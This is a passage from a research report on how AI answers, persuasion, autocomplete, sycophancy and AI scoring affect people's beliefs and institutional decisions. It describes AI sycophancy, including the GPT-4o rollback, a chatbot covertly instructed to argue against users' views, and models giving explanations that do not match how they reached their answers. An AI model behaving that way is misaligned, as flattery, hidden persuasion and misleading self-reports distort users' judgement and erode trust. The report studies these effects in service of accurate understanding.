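| Helpful assistant | 93% correct | 85% correct |
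| Assistant giving wrong answers | 81% correct | 20% correct |

People's average confidence in their answers stayed around 4.5 out of 5 whether they had no assistant, a good one or a deceptive one. In the round with the deceptive assistant, people had not watched the relevant part for 60% of the questions about longer videos, so the larger drop applied to most of those answers.

The drop is larger than everyday use would produce because the assistant first earned people's trust over two rounds and then gave wrong answers more than 90% of the time, far more often than AI Overviews do. People also chose whether to watch the video, so those who skipped it may have been less careful to begin with.

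### What people would have learned otherwise

Error rates alone can't show whether AI answers leave people better or worse informed. As The Decoder points out, the accuracy test did not measure whether users would have found better answers in ordinary search results, and websites contain mistakes too.

The video figures allow a rough estimate of how an assistant affects accuracy. Suppose the assistant is wrong 9% of the time, the error rate of AI Overviews in February. Suppose also that people using it score as in the "did not watch" column of the table, answering 85% of questions correctly when it is right and 20% when it is wrong. Overall, they would answer about 79% correctly (0.91 × 85 + 0.09 × 20), compared with 50% for people who skipped the video and had no help, and 86% for people who watched it. On these numbers, the assistant's effect depends on what people would otherwise have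 done. It greatly improves accuracy for those who would have guessed and slightly reduces it for those who would have watched the video. The estimate does, however, use an error rate from a different task.

Few studies directly compare AI answers with ordinary search, and so far the best-supported benefit is speed. Møller and colleagues cite experiments in the United States and Britain in which chatbots improved people's political knowledge compared with no help, but only about as much as ordinary Google search. Aral and colleagues cite two other experiments in which AI search halved the time people needed and was about as accurate as ordinary search when the model was right, but people relied on it too much when it was wrong.

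AI answers can also explain a topic to people who would not have managed to read the sources, though this benefit is harder to measure. AI Overviews were available in seven countries in 2024 and in 229 countries and territories in 2025. The experiments mostly recruited people in the United States and Britain, who have many good pages to choose from in their own language. Elsewhere, the gains could be larger, or the errors could be more frequent.

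### Conditions for trusting AI answers

Marchal and colleagues set out conditions that *epistemic agents* should meet before people rely on them. They use the term for AI systems that pursue knowledge-related goals without constant human input and change the information around them. An AI Overview is at most a simple epistemic agent, but most of the conditions apply to it.

A trustworthy agent must first be competent, and its developers must demonstrate this separately for each field it works in. It should distinguish established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, which current models often confuse. It should also keep up with events, which is hard to measure with the fixed sets of questions that most tests use. AI Overviews do fairly well on factual questions with settled answers. Breaking news is harder, and Google seems to recognise this, since Grossman and colleagues got an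 overview for only about 5% of queries that had begun trending in the previous five days.

Honesty about uncertainty is another condition, and current products meet it poorly. Every AI Overview carries the same notice that AI can make mistakes, which doesn't help readers tell which answers to doubt. When a man in Toronto asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, the overview stated that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, directly above a newspaper headline about it. Aral and colleagues propose highlighting how confident the system is in each part of an answer and marking claims that reputable sources dispute.

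Marchal and colleagues also want agents to serve people's long-term understanding as well as their immediate curiosity, for example by asking users what they think before giving a finished answer. They admit that users may find this unhelpful or pedantic. Beyond the agents, they want support for journalists, librarians and others who produce and check knowledge, and protected collections of human-vetted material that AI systems can use as a reference.

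The most demanding condition is *falsifiability*, which means that people must be able to find out if an answer is wrong. On request, the agent should explain how it chose its sources, how it weighed conflicting evidence and what would change its conclusion. AI Overviews offer only links. A reader who followed them in the Marley case would have found two dates on Wikipedia but no explanation of why the system had picked the wrong one. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't yet solve this, because models often give plausible reasons that don't match how they reached the answer. Some people also skip long explanations, and others trust an answer more simply because it comes with an explanation.

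Aral and colleagues recommend a simpler improvement, which is to link every substantial claim to the exact passage that supports it. This would make checking much quicker for the people who do it, but in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, nearly three-quarters of searches with an overview ended without a click to any outside page.

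## Evaluation: how AI advice changes what people think

People also ask AI systems to evaluate facts for them, for example to judge whether a policy is a good idea or who was right in a quarrel. The system can then change their judgement by arguing for a position, agreeing with what they already believe, or doing the thinking so that they never work out a view of their own. In experiments, the effects range from negligible to large, depending mostly on what the comparison group did and how soon after the advice researchers asked participants for their views.

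### Arguing: AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how persuasive AI models and increasingly skilled people were in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

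The human persuaders had every incentive to do well. The 56 debaters included four world champions, and they chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The AI still beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
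|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Many of the debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They did not become measurably more persuasive, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

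The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up. This suggests that listeners provide little protection against a persuasive AI that is wrong, and that accuracy depends on whoever builds and instructs it.

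The AI was also better at persuading people to give away money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. The AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with the control group, while the canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to detect. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

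### Covert arguments in everyday use

Researchers running persuasion experiments usually pay participants to discuss a political topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app, and 3,160 people used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

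For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The effect of the covert argument is statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). On a more precise index of three questions, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for the covert argument and 0.36 for the open conversation.

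The covert arguments were rare and short. Basic income came up in 3.4% of the treated group's conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of that group had never encountered it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics for everyone. Even then, 40% of the treated group never encountered it. When the subject did come up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among people who encountered the argument, the estimated effect was about a fifth of the open conversation's.

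Some of the gap between 1 and 21 points may also come from timing. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while the effects of most covert arguments had days or weeks to fade. Among people whose conversations offered an opening to bring up basic income in the last day before the survey, the covert effect was about three times the average. The researchers did not randomise who had such an opening, so this result only suggests that timing matters.

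These results are evidence against the fear that a company could covertly change millions of people's views by adding a line to its chatbot's instructions. Opinions on basic income should be relatively easy to shift, since few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to everyday talk about work and money. Views on a prominent election issue would probably move less. Velez and colleagues also cite figures from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, showing that only about 0.5% of US conversations were about elections and voting. Users whose chatbot had the covert instruction rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

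But a determined company could do more than the researchers did, such as training a model to be persuasive, steering it towards slanted sources, or having it argue harder at a higher risk of exposure. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to favour it. Participants' attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The main obstacle to covert persuasion seems to be getting people to discuss the subject.

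### Biased autocomplete

That obstacle doesn't apply to writing assistants, because the user has already chosen the subject. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that favoured one side, and it changed both what they wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards.

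Several of the same researchers extended this work in *Science Advances* with two experiments involving 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, participants wrote an essay about standardised testing in schools while the software suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept with the tab key. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote without help. Even the participants who accepted no suggestions, about 30%, shifted. People who read the same arguments as a list before writing shifted less.

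In the second experiment, the researchers measured opinions weeks beforehand and used four other topics, including the death penalty and fracking. Opinions again moved towards the AI's side, while the control group's did not. Telling people about the bias made no difference, whether before or after they wrote. About three-quarters of those who had the AI's help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

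The reason for the shift is still uncertain. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with AI stop drawing ideas from memory and start judging and elaborating on its suggestions. They may then fail to recall arguments for the other side. People may also adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, though this would not explain why those who rejected every suggestion also shifted.

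On a five-point scale, the covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.05 points and the open conversation by 0.49. Biased autocomplete therefore had roughly the same effect as the open conversation, though most users did not realise it had influenced them. The comparison is loose because the topics and participants differed, and suggestions written to favour one side are more slanted than those an ordinary assistant is likely to offer. Still, someone trying to influence opinion covertly would probably have more effect through a tool people use to write about politics than through a chatbot that brings politics into a conversation about holidays.

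Mor Naaman, one of the autocomplete researchers, told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could flip an election. The number is plausible, but the change in opinion would have to last until election day and affect votes as well as survey answers. The autocomplete experiments measured opinions only in the short term.

### Agreeing: how training on approval produces sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its replies less accurate. It can arise unintentionally from how companies train chatbots. The model writes several replies to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes replies like the higher-rated ones more likely. One possible signal is whether users gave similar replies a thumbs-up.

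Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone asks an AI about a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 for quality and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and has a 90% chance. If quality makes up 80% of the training reward and approval 20%, the candid reply earns the higher reward, 0.74 to 0.58. If they count equally, the flattering reply does, 0.70 to 0.65. The model can learn to flatter even if no single user prefers flattery very strongly.

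In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model made it more sycophantic, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI noted that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

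OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Testing missed the failure because, like the training, it relied too heavily on user approval. Users in small-scale trials liked the new version, as one would expect if it flattered them. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because the test results were good. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.

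### Whether agreeable advice distorts decisions

Ordinary models are sycophantic too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's verdict was against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

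Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves about a point more in the right than the other group did, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and rated its replies 9% higher. The sycophantic AI's replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain these results.

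Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, argue that comparing two AIs cannot show what people would have decided without one, so their experiment included a group with no chatbot. The 1,500 participants faced decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then some consulted an AI, and then everyone decided.

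The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet the decisions of people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of people without AI, whereas advice that pushed people further in the direction they already favoured should have driven them apart. On questions with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. When the researchers instructed the AI to be far more sycophantic, decisions converged less but were still no further apart than without AI. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome beforehand, 82% expected the AI to drive people apart.

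Conlon and Schwardmann think that users learn something from the advice and discount the flattery they have come to expect. This fits their finding that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others. It also explains why extra sycophancy mattered, since people had not learned to expect that much.

Discounting is harder when the AI selects the evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a user who has a hypothesis, *h*\*, and asks for examples. An impartial source would draw each example, *d*, from the true process, p(*d* | true process). A sycophantic AI draws it from p(*d* | *h*\*), so it always fits the user's hypothesis. Suppose the true rule for a number puzzle is "any even numbers" and the user guesses "even numbers that go up by two". If the AI offers 8, 10, 12, a user who takes this as a random example will reasonably become more confident,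 because the broader rule would usually have produced something else. In the accompanying experiment, people using an ordinary GPT model grew more confident over three rounds, while people given random examples of the true rule saw sequences that contradicted their guess.

The two lines of evidence can be compatible. An AI can give an investor new information about investing even while flattering them, but in a quarrel it has only the user's account, so it has less to offer besides agreement. This may be why the most worrying results come from studies of personal advice, although those studies also compared a sycophantic AI with another AI rather than with no AI.

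*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with an AI every other day. Those with a sycophantic AI became almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with a neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but spent as much time with others. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, participants blamed the other person in a conflict no more after one conversation with a sycophantic AI than after one with a neutral AI. This seems inconsistent with Cheng and colleagues' result. One possible reason is that a neutral AI presents several perspectives without taking sides, so it differs less from a sycophantic AI than one that challenges the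 user does.

It is also unclear whether competition will make chatbots more sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled AIs, and 55% chose the sycophantic one over neutral and challenging versions, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated an objective AI at 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic. Yet Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and 102 other models showed no trend towards more sycophancy over time. Companies may already have settled near the level of sycophancy users like best. If so, sycophancy is less likely to increase, but its present level may still be a concern.

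### Doing the thinking: cognitive and belief offloading

*Cognitive offloading* means handing a mental task to an outside aid, as people do when they save passwords on a computer. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, define *belief offloading* as a special case in which the aid helps form, maintain or revise a belief. Their definition sets three conditions:

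- **Uptake:** the person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the AI produced.
- **Formation:** the person reasons from the belief or acts on it.
- **Integration:** the belief persists and guides the person in other situations.

In an example from Guingrich and colleagues, someone new to Cambridge asks an AI where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. Looking up a shop that meets the newcomer's own criteria is ordinary cognitive offloading. It becomes belief offloading if the newcomer keeps shopping there, comes to identify with its customers and never considers the cheaper shop they would have chosen based on their own values. Guingrich and colleagues proposed this idea but did not test it. Persuasion experiments provide good evidence of uptake and some evidence of action, such as the charity donations, but most effects fade within months, which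 suggests that integration is less common.

There is better evidence that people lose practice at a task when AI does it for them. Much of the earlier evidence was correlational. If a survey finds that heavy AI users reason less well, the reason may be that people who find reasoning difficult use AI more. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, avoided this problem by assigning people at random.

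In the first experiment, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, some with an AI assistant in a sidebar that had access to the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. The difference is probably exaggerated, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with the assistant could pass that test by copying its answers.

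The second experiment excluded people on the basis of a short test before the AI appeared. Among the remaining 585, the gap was smaller, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The researchers also asked how people had used the assistant:

| Group | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 77% | 7% |
| Everyone who had the assistant | 71% | 10% |
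| – asked mainly for answers | 65% | 13% |
| – asked for hints or explanations | 76% | 5% |
| – did not use it | 89% | 7% |

The harm was concentrated among people who asked the AI for answers. However, they chose to use it that way, so they may have been less motivated from the start. The groups scored similarly on the initial test, but that test had only three easy problems, so it cannot rule this out. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people also did worse once the AI was gone.

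Liu and colleagues' results are better evidence of missed practice than of damage to existing skills. The control group had just done a dozen problems themselves, while many people with AI had copied answers. Payment also did not depend on correct answers, so participants lost no money by giving up. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so they don't show what months of use would do. Liu and colleagues cite two longer trials with similar results. In one, high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, and in the other, undergraduates did worse after coursework with AI help.

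Losing a skill is a problem when people need it to notice the AI's mistakes, as officials do when they review automated scores. It is not always a problem; few people, for example, regret forgetting phone numbers.

### Benefits and tested remedies

AI persuasion can also correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than open conversation had in their own study. These results call for the same caution as those on harmful persuasion, because researchers arranged the conversations, and people who firmly believe a conspiracy theory may seldom ask a chatbot to argue against it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, so the benefit depends on what the AI argues for.

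Distrust can weaken the benefit too. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT did less to correct people's misconceptions when they saw it as politically biased. The scepticism that protects people from a manipulative chatbot also makes them less likely to believe an accurate one.

Warnings have had mixed results. They did not counter the influence of biased autocomplete, but Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that they helped in simulated medical decisions. Telling people how often the AI was wrong, rather than how often it was right, made them less likely to follow its mistakes or pick up its biases. Perhaps warnings work better when there is a correct answer to look for, as there is in a medical decision but not in writing about the death penalty.

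Hints are more promising than complete answers for protecting skills. In the high-school trial that Liu and colleagues cite, a version of the AI designed as a tutor partly avoided the harm to later performance. A tutor like this lacks some of the convenience that draws people to AI, so schools may adopt it more readily than people who just want to finish a task.

Another suggestion is to have people commit to a view before they see the AI's. Naaman does this by writing down his own thoughts before he turns to an AI. There is little evidence that this works. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of a biased AI. When the AI disagreed, they still switched to its answer about a third of the time, and their own judgements became more biased. The experiment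 did not test whether committing first helps, so people might have switched even more often without it.

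## Evaluation: AI scores in institutional decisions

When an institution uses AI to score people or their work, the person who reads the score is usually not the person it affects. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice can ignore the answer, but a job applicant may never learn that a model ranked her below the cutoff. Whether AI scoring is good for the people it affects depends on how the institution turns a score into a decision and how many other institutions use the same model.

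### From a goal to a decision

A typical AI assessment has five steps, and each can settle a question that people disagree about:

1. The institution turns its goal into criteria. An employer who wants good staff might ask for the most "qualified" applicants, which could mean the most productive, the best leaders or the easiest to work with.
2. It turns each case into something the software can read. The US tax authority's Interactive Tax Assistant asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether an expense was "necessary". People with unusual circumstances have to pick the nearest answer, and may learn later that the courts disagree with the result.
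3. The system produces a score, a label or a ranking.
4. The institution applies a threshold. A platform can define harmful content clearly and still have to decide how harmful a post must be before it comes down.
5. A member of staff approves the result or changes it.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) discusses these examples and one from Iowa. In 2023, a school district there used ChatGPT to screen library books under a law against those that depict "sex acts", so that staff would not have to review each one. The Bible has passages that might count. If the model answers yes or no, the district gets a decision on the Bible without anyone discussing what the law should cover.

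The scoring step has a limit of its own. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write it as:

ŷ = J(x, C)

*x* is the case, *C* is the criteria and any other material the institution supplies, *J* is the model and *ŷ* is the verdict. The model can draw only on *x*, *C* and what it learned in training. It can judge whether a résumé describes relevant experience, but not whether the applicant has it. Newer "agentic" judges can look things up or run code before they decide. You et al. compared five of these judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains, but the benchmarks mostly concerned which answers people prefer, where outside evidence probably matters less.

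### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term *ambiguity collapse* for cases in which a word has several legitimate meanings and a language model picks one, bypassing the debate people would normally have about it. Courts and medical bodies also have to settle on meanings, but they usually follow a known procedure, give their reasons and allow appeals. A model's choice of meaning typically comes with none of these, and an institution can apply it to thousands of cases.

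One US insurance dispute depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning. Its response was that the installation could count, but other prompts produced the opposite answer. "Landscaping" might refer to how land looks, to the upkeep of plants or to any change in the surroundings. A judge would ordinarily compare these meanings and defend a choice between them, but a confident yes from a model makes that choice look like a fact about English. Similarly, a manager who asks a model to name the most qualified candidate may not realise that the answer depends on the model's definition of "qualified".

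Comparing several models can expose these hidden choices. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of models applied the broad principles that Anthropic has used to train its models. The panel disagreed about what would benefit humanity in 85% of scenarios. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that tightening the wording until the models agree would only hide the problem, because reasonable people also disagree about what benefits humanity.

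That objection is convincing for moral principles but less so for routine administration. A tax office has to treat similar expenses alike, so it needs a single reading of "necessary". Officials should choose that reading openly, and taxpayers should be able to challenge it. The paper is also conceptual and does not measure how often models settle questions that staff would otherwise have debated. Overworked officials might not debate such questions even without a model.

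Institutions can also use a model's inconsistency to find hard cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a moderation process that tests each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the post is probably borderline, and the system sends it to the people who write the policy.

### Why human approval often fails as a check

Institutions commonly rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as a safeguard that every legal regime, including the EU's AI Act, relies on.

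Reviewers can trust an AI score too much or too little. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. It leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems the system did not flag. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when the algorithm is known to be more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

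*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found strong automation bias in a hiring experiment. The researchers asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. The researchers matched the résumés for quality and used names and club memberships to signal race. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, participants chose its candidates up to 90% of the time. Some people followed the recommendations even though they considered them poor or unimportant.

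Some of the simulated systems were more biased than real ones, recommending only white candidates or only non-white ones. The candidates were also about equally qualified, so following the AI never meant choosing someone visibly worse. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether reviewers catch obvious errors. It provides better evidence about discrimination, which a reviewer may be unable to see in any single decision. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that rules requiring a human in the loop do not adequately address the problem.

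People resisted wrong advice more often in Kahn and colleagues' experiment. The participants were 236 US Army cadets from West Point and 702 members of the public, who were young people with some university education from nine countries. They classified aircraft in images as friendly or hostile, saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The main results cover the easier images, where people could check the answer themselves. Members of the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of all trials with AI advice, and cadets did so in 3.9%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 18% and 8%. Military training may explain the difference, but the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar.

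Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make algorithm aversion much more common than automation bias. This figure is probably too high because it counts everyone who kept their first answer when the AI was right. The number of trials implies that many of these people had already given the same answer as the AI.

The two experiments' results may differ partly because Kahn and colleagues had people answer before they saw the advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which answering first reduced over-reliance on AI. But in an earlier experiment, people who judged faces often switched to a biased AI's answer even after giving their own.

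Experts may also be less prone to automation bias than the volunteers used in many experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the evidence was much weaker in the studies of this kind that did find automation bias.

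Working conditions can cancel out this advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to fix its errors when doing so took extra effort. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reliable system's rare mistakes can therefore be harder to catch. Reviewers can also undo any benefits a system has. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that judges in Kentucky at first adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool, then gradually returned to their earlier practices.

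In scientific peer review, a judgement that is supposed to be human may come from an AI. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, studied ICML 2026, a machine learning conference with more than 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. The conference banned some reviewers from using language models and allowed others to use them in limited ways. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted to using a model anyway, and 36.5% of the others admitted to at least one forbidden use. Only 1,486 people responded, so the true rates could be quite different. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, that AI wrote the full text of about 21% of the reviews for another conference, ICLR 2026. It also cites a study that found AI-assisted reviews raise papers' scores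 and acceptance rates.

### When many institutions share a model

In a *monoculture*, many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models, so their errors coincide. Suppose each of ten employers has a 0.2 probability of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all use one model in the same way, they all make the same mistake, and the probability is one in five. The average number of wrongful rejections is two out of ten in both cases, so an auditor who checked each employer separately would notice no difference.

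*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes Kyle Behm, an American job-seeker who was rejected by one firm after another. He eventually learned that the firms all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

Hedden and Raghavan nevertheless doubt that monoculture shuts more people out. With 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people end up without a job however the employers choose. Under a shared ranking, the runner-up at one firm becomes the first choice at the next. The one-in-five figure assumes that each firm rejects everyone below a fixed standard, even if this leaves jobs unfilled.

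This reply works well for hiring but less well where places are not limited. A platform can remove any number of posts, and a benefits office can flag any number of claims as suspicious, so a shared error can increase the total number of people harmed. Even in hiring, a shared model that never changes could reject the same people each time they look for work.

Sharing a model can also hurt the employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analyse two firms that each hire one person. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own evaluator or a more accurate shared tool. The firms then choose in random order, each taking its highest-ranked applicant still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild conditions, there is a level of accuracy for the tool at which each firm does better by using it, whatever the other firm does,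 yet both would do better if neither used it.

For example, suppose that one of three applicants is good and the other two are unsuitable. A firm's own evaluator ranks the good applicant first two-thirds of the time, and otherwise ranks her second or third equally often. The shared tool ranks her first 76% of the time, second 12% and third 12%. These invented numbers give each firm the following chances of hiring her:

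| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own evaluator | 46% | 42% |
| This firm uses the tool | 52% | 44% |

The tool is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it. Each firm's chance of hiring her then falls from 46% to 44%, and the chance that either firm hires her falls from 92% to 88%. With a shared tool, the second firm takes the next name on the same flawed list instead of using a separate evaluator, which could correct the first firm's mistake.

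The paradox disappears if the tool is accurate enough. In this example, a tool that ranked the good applicant first more than about 83% of the time would leave both firms better off. Later work also suggests that the damage is limited. Hedden and Raghavan cite a more general model in which firms choose among several tools. In that model, self-interested choices at worst halve the total value of the people hired, and usually reduce it by much less. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in markets of this kind. These results concern the average quality of hires and do not show whether the same people keep losing out.

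### How similar the models' errors are

Employers that buy different models may still get similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

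Different AI models also make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation may be an artefact, because the models had probably seen the answers to certain questions in training.

Such correlations greatly reduce the value of a second opinion. If *N* forecasters are equally good and each pair's errors have a correlation of *ρ*, a standard formula gives the number of independent forecasters they are worth:

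N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies provide about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Running a model ten times and taking a vote therefore adds little over running it once, though it may look like consulting a panel.

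These measurements depend on how often independent models would be expected to make the same errors. If a question has one very tempting wrong answer, even unrelated models will tend to choose it. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of monoculture can almost vanish when researchers choose a different baseline or a different set of models and questions. Shared errors can still harm the people concerned, whatever their cause, but buying more varied models won't help much if the errors occur because the cases are hard.

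Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated hiring, using real résumés and 20 models. Each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of the applicants rejected by every model-using firm may have been unsuited to the job. If every firm had used the same model for the same job, they would all have rejected the same three-quarters of applicants.

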